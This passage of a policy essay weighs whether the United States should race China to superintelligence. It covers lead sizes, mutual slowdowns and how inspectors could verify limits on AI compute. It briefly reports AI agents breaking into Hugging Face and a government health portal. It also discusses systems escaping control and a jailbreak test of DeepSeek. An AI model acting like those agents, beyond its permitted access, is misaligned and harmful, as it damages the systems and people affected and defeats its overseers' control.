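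Chinese citizens have at least as much to fear if their own government wins. Anthropic says the Chinese state already uses facial recognition and other surveillance against people in Xinjiang, and expects that if authoritarian regimes lead in AI, the results will be bad for their own citizens as well as for others. An official in Beijing who put the Chinese people first would have to weigh that danger before deciding to race.

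### A less careful rival

Even if nobody could dominate anyone, a careless rival might build a system that escaped its control and killed people everywhere. If the United States slowed down, its citizens might face the same catastrophe from a Chinese system, having given up their chance of winning without becoming any safer.

Anthropic gives some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. In 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the American government, tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with a common trick for getting around safeguards. The model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Chinese companies also often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

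This is good evidence about misuse, and Americans are right to worry about criminals with such models. It is much weaker evidence about loss of control, because a model that refuses to help a bomb-maker may still pursue goals of its own. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from OpenAI, an American company. Anthropic also competes with the laboratories it criticises. Still, a government cannot assume that its rival will be as careful as it is.

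Suppose that the first superintelligent system determines whether a catastrophe occurs, and that the chance of one is 30 per cent if the system is Chinese and 10 per cent if it is American and carefully built. If each country is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk is 20 per cent. Now suppose that racing raises the American chance of finishing first to 80 per cent, but haste makes the American system more dangerous. If the risk from that system rises to 15 per cent, the overall risk falls to 18 per cent. If it rises to 20 per cent, the overall risk rises to 22 per cent. Racing makes Americans safer only if the risk from their own system stays below 17.5 per cent. These numbers are also invented, but they show that a careful country can lose its advantage over a careless one by hurrying.

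The calculation also assumes that China stops once the United States has won. If it doesn't, the careless Chinese system arrives a few months later anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that the dangers of AI don't end with the first AGI, since later and more powerful systems may escape control or fall into the wrong hands. To protect its citizens from a careless rival, the winner would have to build defences against whatever the rival produced or force it to stop, which might require a decisive advantage. If such an advantage is out of reach, the fear of a careless rival is a much weaker reason to race.

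If American companies slowed down, their Chinese rivals might slow down too. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier by employing talented staff, exploiting loopholes in American export controls and distilling American models. An American pause would leave them with less to copy. Since not all their progress could come from copying, the pause would probably delay a Chinese superintelligence without preventing it. That delay would give researchers everywhere more time to learn how to control these systems, but the pause would also give China a chance to catch up.

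### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner wants a large American lead partly because he accepts that superintelligence could escape control. Developers might need to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of their computing power from capabilities to safety. They could do so and still finish first if they had a two-year lead, but he thinks that with only a two-month lead they would rush ahead for fear of being overtaken.

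Anthropic makes the same point about a close race, and it fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader takes more care when its lead is larger. A lead can clearly improve safety, but a country that gains one by hurrying has already used up some of the time the lead is supposed to provide.

The table shows how this works, again with invented numbers. A country is "ready" on the date it could build superintelligence if it ignored the danger. The United States can use the time between the two dates for safety work without being overtaken.

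| What happens | United States ready | China ready | Months to spend on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The United States is careful** | Month 30 | Month 36 | 6 |
| **The United States races and China doesn't react** | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 |
| **The United States races and China speeds up** | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 |
| **The United States is careful and slows China down** | Month 30 | Month 48 | 18 |

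In the first two rows, the United States has to build its system by month 36 to stay ahead. Racing therefore creates no extra time overall. It gives researchers six more months with a nearly finished system and six fewer months to prepare for it. That trade may be worthwhile if they can learn about dangerous systems only by studying powerful ones. In the third row, China reacts by speeding up, and superintelligence arrives six months sooner.

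The last row is close to what Anthropic recommends, which is tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips and measures against distillation. Anthropic thinks these could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. A government could take these steps without reducing precaution at home, so it would not have to race. It would still have to consider how China might respond, including over Taiwan.

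A lead also protects nobody unless the leader uses it to pause for safety work. Aschenbrenner's first and third claims are in tension on this point. If a lead of a few months could decide who rules the world, a leader that pauses for six months takes an enormous risk. Officials who believe his claim about domination will find it hard to follow his advice about safety unless they are years ahead and know it. They may not know how far ahead they are, because a rival can hide its progress.

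Rendall and colleagues doubt that the present American government would want to use its lead this way. They find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. In early 2025 its Department of Government Efficiency tried to dismiss all federal employees still on probation, who included most of those working on AI. The administration's July 2025 plan included some work on safety but no promise to stop at any level of danger, and Aschenbrenner's argument depends on such a promise.

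### Bargaining from strength

Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a treaty on AI safety "fanciful" if the race is close. Once both governments understand superintelligence well enough to fear it, he argues, they will also see that finishing a few months late could leave them permanently behind. He thinks each would then be tempted to break the agreement and would expect the other to do the same. He wants the United States to gain a clear lead and use it to enforce safety rules on everyone else. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts, and it also expects those talks to go best while the United States has a large advantage.

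Strength helps in a negotiation, because a country that expects to lose a race has more reason to accept a deal that cancels it. A country that can still race can also offer its own restraint as part of the deal, while one that has already stopped for good has given that up without getting anything in return. This is a strong argument against an unconditional halt.

But a large lead can also make agreement harder. The leader has less reason to offer generous terms, since it expects to win anyway. The trailing country may fear that the leader will grow even stronger and then abandon the agreement. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country also becomes less willing to hold back as it falls further behind. Fear of losing control of AI, however, could lead either side to negotiate, no matter how strong it was.

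Aschenbrenner takes nuclear weapons as his precedent. The United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear power in return for giving up the bomb, and backed the offer with its military strength. But from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control and built its own bomb. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, when both superpowers had large arsenals and wanted to keep other countries from acquiring the bomb. This history suggests that a leader can impose rules on weaker countries more easily than on its closest competitor.

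Rendall and colleagues also question how the plan would work. The United States would first have to reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive attack. It would then have to frighten the Chinese government into accepting American rules, or disarm and overthrow it without unacceptable harm. American citizens would suffer much of that harm if the attempt led to nuclear war.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

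All four claims are more pressing if China is already trying to build superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI policy, argues that it isn't. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he finds no support for it in public rhetoric, investment or the concentration of resources.

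Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to further signs that neither country was in a full race by mid-2025. Governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. States racing for a decisive weapon would probably have stopped sharing people and models this way. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, finds that looser controls and commercial deals depart from the security response he predicted.

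Some Chinese companies do talk about superintelligence. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Rendall and colleagues mention an NBC News report from the following month on this new kind of talk. Anthropic reports that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles. It also reports that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models to themselves, which weakens one of the signs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum relied on.

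These facts are compatible with Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. A chief executive's ambitions are not a state programme, and American companies made similar statements long before their government spoke of winning a race. An army can also buy AI for its drones without expecting superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage. Much of China's official effort seems to go into spreading AI through the economy and into robots, both priorities of the AI+ Initiative that Anthropic describes. But Ó hÉigeartaigh relies on public evidence, and a government planning a bid for dominance would try to hide its plans. Because a very large project would be hard to hide, the public evidence makes a large Chinese race to superintelligence unlikely at present, but it does not rule out a smaller or newer project.

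In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party woke up to AGI. He did not claim that the race had begun in earnest, but he advised Americans to plan on facing an all-out Chinese effort. American behaviour could influence that effort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races may convince its rival that racing is the only way to avoid domination. The rival may also conclude that no agreement is possible. If China reacted this way, Americans who raced because they feared a Chinese effort would help to cause it.

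Aschenbrenner would answer that China will recognise AI's importance anyway, because it can see the new systems, the soaring profits and the enormous data centres. He is probably right that American restraint could not hide this. But the Chinese government could invest heavily in AI as a valuable industry without trying to beat the United States to superintelligence whatever the risk. It would have more reason to race if American leaders kept promising to dominate the world.

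### How far ahead is the United States?

The size of the gap determines how much a government could slow down before its rival overtook it. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the best American systems were "at least several months ahead" of the best Chinese ones, and acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain. That is much shorter than the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety. At ten times the normal pace of progress, a six-month lead would equal about five years of ordinary progress, well short of the 20 to 30 years in his Gulf War example.

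The gap in computing power is much larger. According to an analysis of company plans cited by Anthropic, the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. That comparison leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips, which would widen the American lead, and the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have obtained, which would narrow it. Another study Anthropic cites estimates that with stricter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories have called the chip shortage a main obstacle.

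Anthropic has a commercial interest in these conclusions, because the policies it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, accuses the company of "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence". The criticism is of Anthropic's whole approach to China and does not include a different estimate of the gap. The chip figures are easier to check than predictions about 2028, and they match complaints from Chinese executives.

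If the United States leads by only several months, it could not pause for a year on its own and be confident of staying ahead. But if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying and lack chips, they might take much longer than several months to pass a leader that had stopped, because copying advances is easier than making them. The present gap does not measure how fast China could advance without American models to copy, so a government would learn more from an estimate of that.

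Whichever figure is better, the United States does not seem to be about to lose. It has time to find out whether China would accept limits before deciding that it must race. Chinese citizens, however, would be exposed to an American lead, and Chinese officials can make all of Aschenbrenner's arguments about domination with the United States as the rival.

### What the reply establishes

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use simple payoffs to show how their doubts change the choice. Only the order of the payoffs matters. The first column gives the view of those who favour racing. In the next, a mutual race is worth less because of its dangers. In the last, racing alone is also worth less, because a decisive advantage may be out of reach.

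| Result for a country's own citizens | Case for racing | With the dangers of a race | With doubts about a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Own country races alone** | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| **Own country holds back alone** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Both race** | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In every column, a country that holds back while its rival races gets the worst result. Even after both of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's corrections, racing scores better than holding back if the rival is certain to race. They don't conclude that the country should race, partly because the table doesn't reflect that human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. They also think no government is certain to race whatever others do. But they don't claim to have shown that a country should stop alone in all circumstances.

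Fear of a rival can therefore give a government that puts its citizens first good reason to reject an unconditional halt by its country alone. This holds if the rival would carry on, if the rival's lead would seriously harm those citizens, and if stopping would do little to make them safer.

The reply that a rival's lead would be worse does not by itself defeat the case for offering to hold back for as long as the rival does. In every column of the table, including the one for people who favour racing, citizens get 3 if both countries hold back and at most 2 if both race. The four claims describe what would happen if a rival went ahead, but under this arrangement the rival holds back too, so neither country dominates the other, no careless system arrives first, and neither country needs a lead in order to be cautious. Chinese citizens have the same reasons to prefer this outcome, so an American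 government need not appeal to Beijing's goodwill.

If the rival cheated, the other country could start racing again, and its citizens would lose only the ground the rival had gained before anyone noticed. A country six months ahead that took three months to discover the cheating would still be ahead, if both had otherwise been moving at the same speed. A lead therefore helps a government that wants mutual restraint, because it makes misjudging the rival less dangerous.

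Aschenbrenner answers that a cheat might not need three months, because in an intelligence explosion a country could break an agreement and reach a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. This is a serious objection to mutual restraint, but it concerns whether governments could detect cheating in time rather than how terrible a rival's lead would be, so a supporter of racing has to argue for it separately.

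### What would make the reply succeed

Racing would be better for citizens than mutual restraint if racing could protect them and no agreement could. An agreement would fail if the rival was determined to race whatever it was offered. A large, secret Chinese project that continued during a supposed pause would be strong evidence of such determination. An agreement would also fail if a state could go from an ordinary AI project to superintelligence in a few weeks, using computers that no foreign government could find.

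But even if an agreement failed, racing would be justified only if it protected citizens better than holding back while improving their country's defences. It would do so if extra speed greatly raised their country's chance of winning, haste made its system only slightly more dangerous, and victory allowed the country to keep both the rival and its own rulers in check. Much better security at American laboratories would make it more plausible that speed would help the United States win, since China could no longer exploit American progress. Binding limits on who could command the winning system would help keep the country's rulers in check.

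The reply would succeed in one case even if both countries were willing to hold back. If the danger of catastrophe and war were very small, and one country were almost certain to win and use its victory well, its citizens might do better in a race than under any agreement. But the more certain that country's government was of winning, the less it could appeal to the danger of a rival's lead.

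## What restraint and cooperation the duty to citizens could require

An agreement can protect citizens only if each government can tell whether the other is keeping it, but a government also has options that rely less on its rival. It can take precautions at home, share safety research and warnings, or slow down for as long as the rival does. More drastically, it can agree to a formal limit that inspectors check, or halt alone. Halting alone relies on the rival most, because the rival has promised nothing and may carry on. The more an option relies on the rival, the more a government must establish before its duty to its citizens can require that option.

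### Precautions that need no partner

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy is a plan to make the American AI industry harder to cripple. It draws on the Cold War, when the superpowers' rivalry became more stable as each protected its nuclear forces well enough that the other could gain little by striking first. The plan also includes defences against new AI-enabled weapons, which would give Americans less to fear from a temporary Chinese lead. Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disaster however it comes about, and to leave future leaders as many choices as possible, without slowing progress towards AGI.

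Jackson's RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) makes a similar case about accidents. Jackson measures a country's success by its net benefit from AI, which is its gains minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that gains 100 from AI and loses 30 to accidents is worse off than one that gains 90 and loses 10, even if the first country has more advanced systems. He describes this approach as a hedge against uncertainty about how the competition will go.

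The claim that a government owes its citizens such precautions depends only on premise 1, that their basic safety comes first, and on evidence that the precautions prevent more harm than they cause. Supporters of racing can accept this claim, since a country that wants to win also needs data centres that survive an attack. But these precautions mostly help with disasters from which a country can recover, and spare data centres would be no use if people permanently lost control of a superintelligent system.

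Checks inside AI companies address that danger more directly. In "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026), Dario Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first of these. Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, external auditors and board committees ("Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development," Associated Press, September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

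Voluntary promises are weak protection because companies can withdraw them, as Anthropic did with its earlier pledge to pause. A government could make audits compulsory for all its companies, so that none would fall behind a domestic competitor by being audited. Chinese companies might gain a little ground, and the government would have to judge whether the added safety was worth it. An audit that took a few weeks and could catch a failure like OpenAI's in July probably would be worth it.

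### Sharing research and warnings

Rendall and colleagues think that a country that learns how to align AI should give the method away, because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues also see a hopeful counterpart to the unilateralist's curse, in which one careless developer can endanger everyone. A single country that solves the alignment problem can help everyone, because others would probably adopt its solution.

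A government owes this to its citizens if an accident in a rival's laboratory would threaten them too (premise 3) and if sharing would improve the rival's safety more than it would increase its power. The second condition is harder to meet for AI than for nuclear weapons. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army, whereas a lock on a bomb doesn't make the bomb more destructive. Governments could share accident reports and tests for deceptive behaviour more safely than they could share training methods.

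Warnings about accidents are even easier to justify, and the two governments have started to arrange them. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's announcement of the dialogue after the September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the two sides would discuss AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for AI-related incidents.

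The White House's document did not specify which agencies would run the channel or which incidents would count, as Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) pointed out. By November 11 the governments were still setting it up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published that day by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

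In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the US or China. Australia has already reported that an agent from OpenAI, a US company, breached a government health data portal. A quick warning could keep the victim from mistaking such an accident for a deliberate attack.

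Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. A reporting law wouldn't help with incidents a company hasn't noticed. OpenAI, for example, was slow to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that relations between the two countries may not allow much more than these limited results. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks the talks could help both governments understand the risks.

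### Slowing down if the rival does

The September agreement covers risks and incidents but does not limit how fast either country develops AI. Arab48 reported that before the summit, Trump opposed new rules that might slow AI, although he said the authorities could step in if necessary. China put more emphasis on human oversight, which is also compatible with moving fast.

A conditional slowdown could start with the American government requiring its companies to wait three months before their next very large training run. The government would extend the delay only if China imposed one too. If China refused, American citizens would lose at most three months of progress.

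A government owes its citizens this offer only if premises 2 and 4 hold when both countries race. A mutual race must endanger its citizens more than slower development by both countries would, and the added danger must outweigh whatever they lose by waiting. The government also needs to find out fairly quickly whether China has slowed down, but it doesn't have to show that its citizens would be better off if it slowed down while China raced.

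Part of this is easy to see from abroad. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres, which satellites can observe without anyone's permission. But satellite pictures do not show what the computers inside are doing, so China could see whether the United States had stopped building data centres but not whether OpenAI had postponed a training run in an existing one.

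### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that inspectors could start counting chips at once by visiting data centres, recording the chips there and installing cameras to ensure that none leave. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because only a few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines.

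Chips that companies bought before an agreement are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, though about a million might remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located data centres holding just 15 per cent of the total, although it was looking only for large ones.

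Large data centres are harder to hide than small ones. A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a computer program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government actively hid a data centre, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice, though 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

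Checking what known computers do is a separate problem. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) estimated how well countries could verify various agreements now and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable now? | After five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|
| **Share knowledge of AI risks** | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
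| **Pool resources for a shared goal** | Yes | Yes |
| **Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computer systems** | No | Maybe |
| **Regulate what data centres compute** | No | Yes |
| **Regulate AI-enabled weapons** | Very limited | Limited |

The main obstacle is secrecy. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to weaken a country's defences. Katzke and Futerman, who draw on this work, expect superintelligence to be an easier case, because a project to build it would look different from most civilian AI and would not yet be part of the economy. This is doubtful if companies approach superintelligence by improving the general-purpose models they already sell. Inspectors would then see the companies' most valuable secrets, and perhaps models that armies also use.

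Harack and colleagues propose a way to check the work without revealing it. A data centre would calculate a short string of characters, called a cryptographic commitment, from the programs and data it used. The string doesn't reveal the data, but anyone who later receives the data can confirm that it matches. If American inspectors wanted to check a Chinese data centre, China would give them the strings and send the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and inspected. Computers there would confirm the match, test whether the work had broken the rules, and give the Americans only the result.

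Some advanced chips already have security features that could produce these commitments. Devices attached to a data centre's network might do the same, and Harack and colleagues think these might be ready after only several months of focused work. Adding new features to the chips themselves would take years. The whole system still needs research, and Harack and colleagues stress that it depends on political will. The signatories of the July 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked for government help with this kind of work. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, they wanted tools to "help humanity deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

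### What a limit could achieve, and for how long

Most proposed treaties limit the computation that developers may use to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. The strictest of several that Koopmanschap and Barten compare is a draft that Aaron Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring from 10²². Inspectors would oversee chips in monitored facilities and keep hardware switched off if they could not verify its use. Other proposals put the ban at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷. More plans followed in 2026, and Rendall and colleagues cite one by the philosopher William MacAskill for a global convention to govern an intelligence explosion.

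The table shows how long a hidden data centre would take to reach each limit if each H100 did 400 trillion useful operations a second.

| Limit on training | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10²⁴ operations** | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| **10²⁵ operations** | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| **10²⁷ operations** | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

A cheat would need nearly 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, to break the loosest limit within a year, but only 1,000 chips running for a month to break the strictest. This doesn't make the strictest limit worse, because a model that barely exceeds it would be much weaker than one that exceeds the loosest, so a small breach might do no harm. Citizens' safety depends on whether a cheat could build a dangerous system before anyone noticed.

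Better algorithms make this easier every year. Suppose a dangerous system needs 10²⁷ operations today, and researchers cut that figure by two-thirds each year. After four years it would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which 10,000 hidden chips could perform in five weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten note that new chips will also fit more computing power into less space, and that developers may learn to train one model on chips scattered among many sites. Katzke and Futerman accept that either better algorithms or scattered training could make control harder. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

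Harack and colleagues concluded that countries could verify rules for data centres, even assuming rapid progress in algorithms and scattered training. This is compatible with the more pessimistic findings, because Harack and colleagues' methods check computers that inspectors know about, while intelligence agencies have to find the others. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise think inspections will fail first at finding hidden chips. A limit is therefore more likely to delay superintelligence than to prevent it permanently. The value of the delay to citizens depends largely on how much safety researchers can learn in the meantime.

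A government owes its citizens a slowdown only if haste adds serious danger, but the conditions for owing them a ban are stricter. Even careful development must be too dangerous at present, inspectors must be able to find a violation in time, and the government must be able to respond without endangering its citizens. Katzke and Futerman think fear of a renewed race and of war would be enough to deter cheating. They quote the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. An airstrike on a nuclear power could start the war that restraint was meant to avoid.

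### If the rival cheats

A critic could say a government fails its citizens if it lets a rival deceive it, however good its intentions. Similarly, a trustee who hands over a ward's savings on a stranger's word does wrong even if the stranger seemed honest.

The comparison is fair, but a trustee may sign a contract after taking proper precautions. The government must also compare being cheated with what would have happened without an agreement. In the earlier model of a ban, with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, citizens get −26 if their government holds back while the rival builds, and −18 if both build. Citizens therefore lose 8 more than in a race if their government trusts a false promise, but lose all 18 if it refuses a sincere offer.

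The next table gives the highest chance of cheating at which an agreement is still better for citizens than a race. It assumes that both countries will race if they have no agreement, and that both will race from an equal position if inspectors catch cheating in time.

| Chance that inspectors catch a cheat in time | 5% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 32% | 69% |
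| **50%** | 49% | 82% |
| **90%** | 83% | 96% |

Inspections matter most when the danger is moderate. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, a government can benefit its own citizens by cheating, so its rival should take that risk seriously. With good inspections, the rival can accept a much higher risk of cheating.

Other safeguards reduce the loss if inspectors fail. A country can keep its nuclear deterrent, strengthen its cyber defences as Frelinger and Mueller advise, and carry out an agreement in stages, making each new concession only after proof that the rival has made its previous one. It can also keep its chips and researchers ready to resume work. But a country that can resume quickly can also cheat quickly, and its rival can see that. Storing idle chips where both sides can watch them would give each some warning of cheating.

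Safeguards can't eliminate the risk. A government that expects a hidden project to reach a decisive advantage within weeks would have good reason to insist on strict chip controls before agreeing to a ban.

### Stopping alone

The objection about deception applies even more strongly to a lone halt, since the rival can continue without deceiving anyone. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to Alibaba's plan to spend more than 53 billion dollars on a path to superintelligence.

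A government owes it to its citizens to halt alone only if premises 2 and 4 hold even when the rival keeps racing. Either its own project must add a great deal to the danger, or the rival's lead must threaten its citizens very little. Alibaba's spending is some evidence that Chinese companies would continue, but it doesn't show how close they are or what the Chinese government would do with a lead.

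A narrower kind of halt is easier to defend. If tests gave the US government strong evidence that an American company's next system would escape control, the government should stop that system whatever China was doing, because an uncontrolled system could not protect Americans from subjection. The halt would cover only that system and last only until researchers had fixed the fault, so the government would not have to give up on AI altogether.

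### What citizens want

If a government is its citizens' agent, their opinions affect what it owes them. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent of Americans wanted superintelligence to wait until it was demonstrably safe. The institute has a strong interest in this result because in October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the institute, report that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding.

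The result is evidence against the claim that Americans want their government to build superintelligence as fast as possible. It is much weaker evidence about what they would want if China refused to stop. Someone could agree that nobody should build an unsafe system and still want the United States to build one before China does. To learn which of the options above citizens prefer, pollsters would have to ask separately about a halt by both countries and a halt by only one.

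If a government is a trustee for its citizens, it is less bound by polls, even when the majority favours restraint. A seriously ill person who hopes that AI will find a cure loses more from delay than most of the people who vote for it. A government that slows AI down for its citizens' sake owes that person faster medical research by other means.
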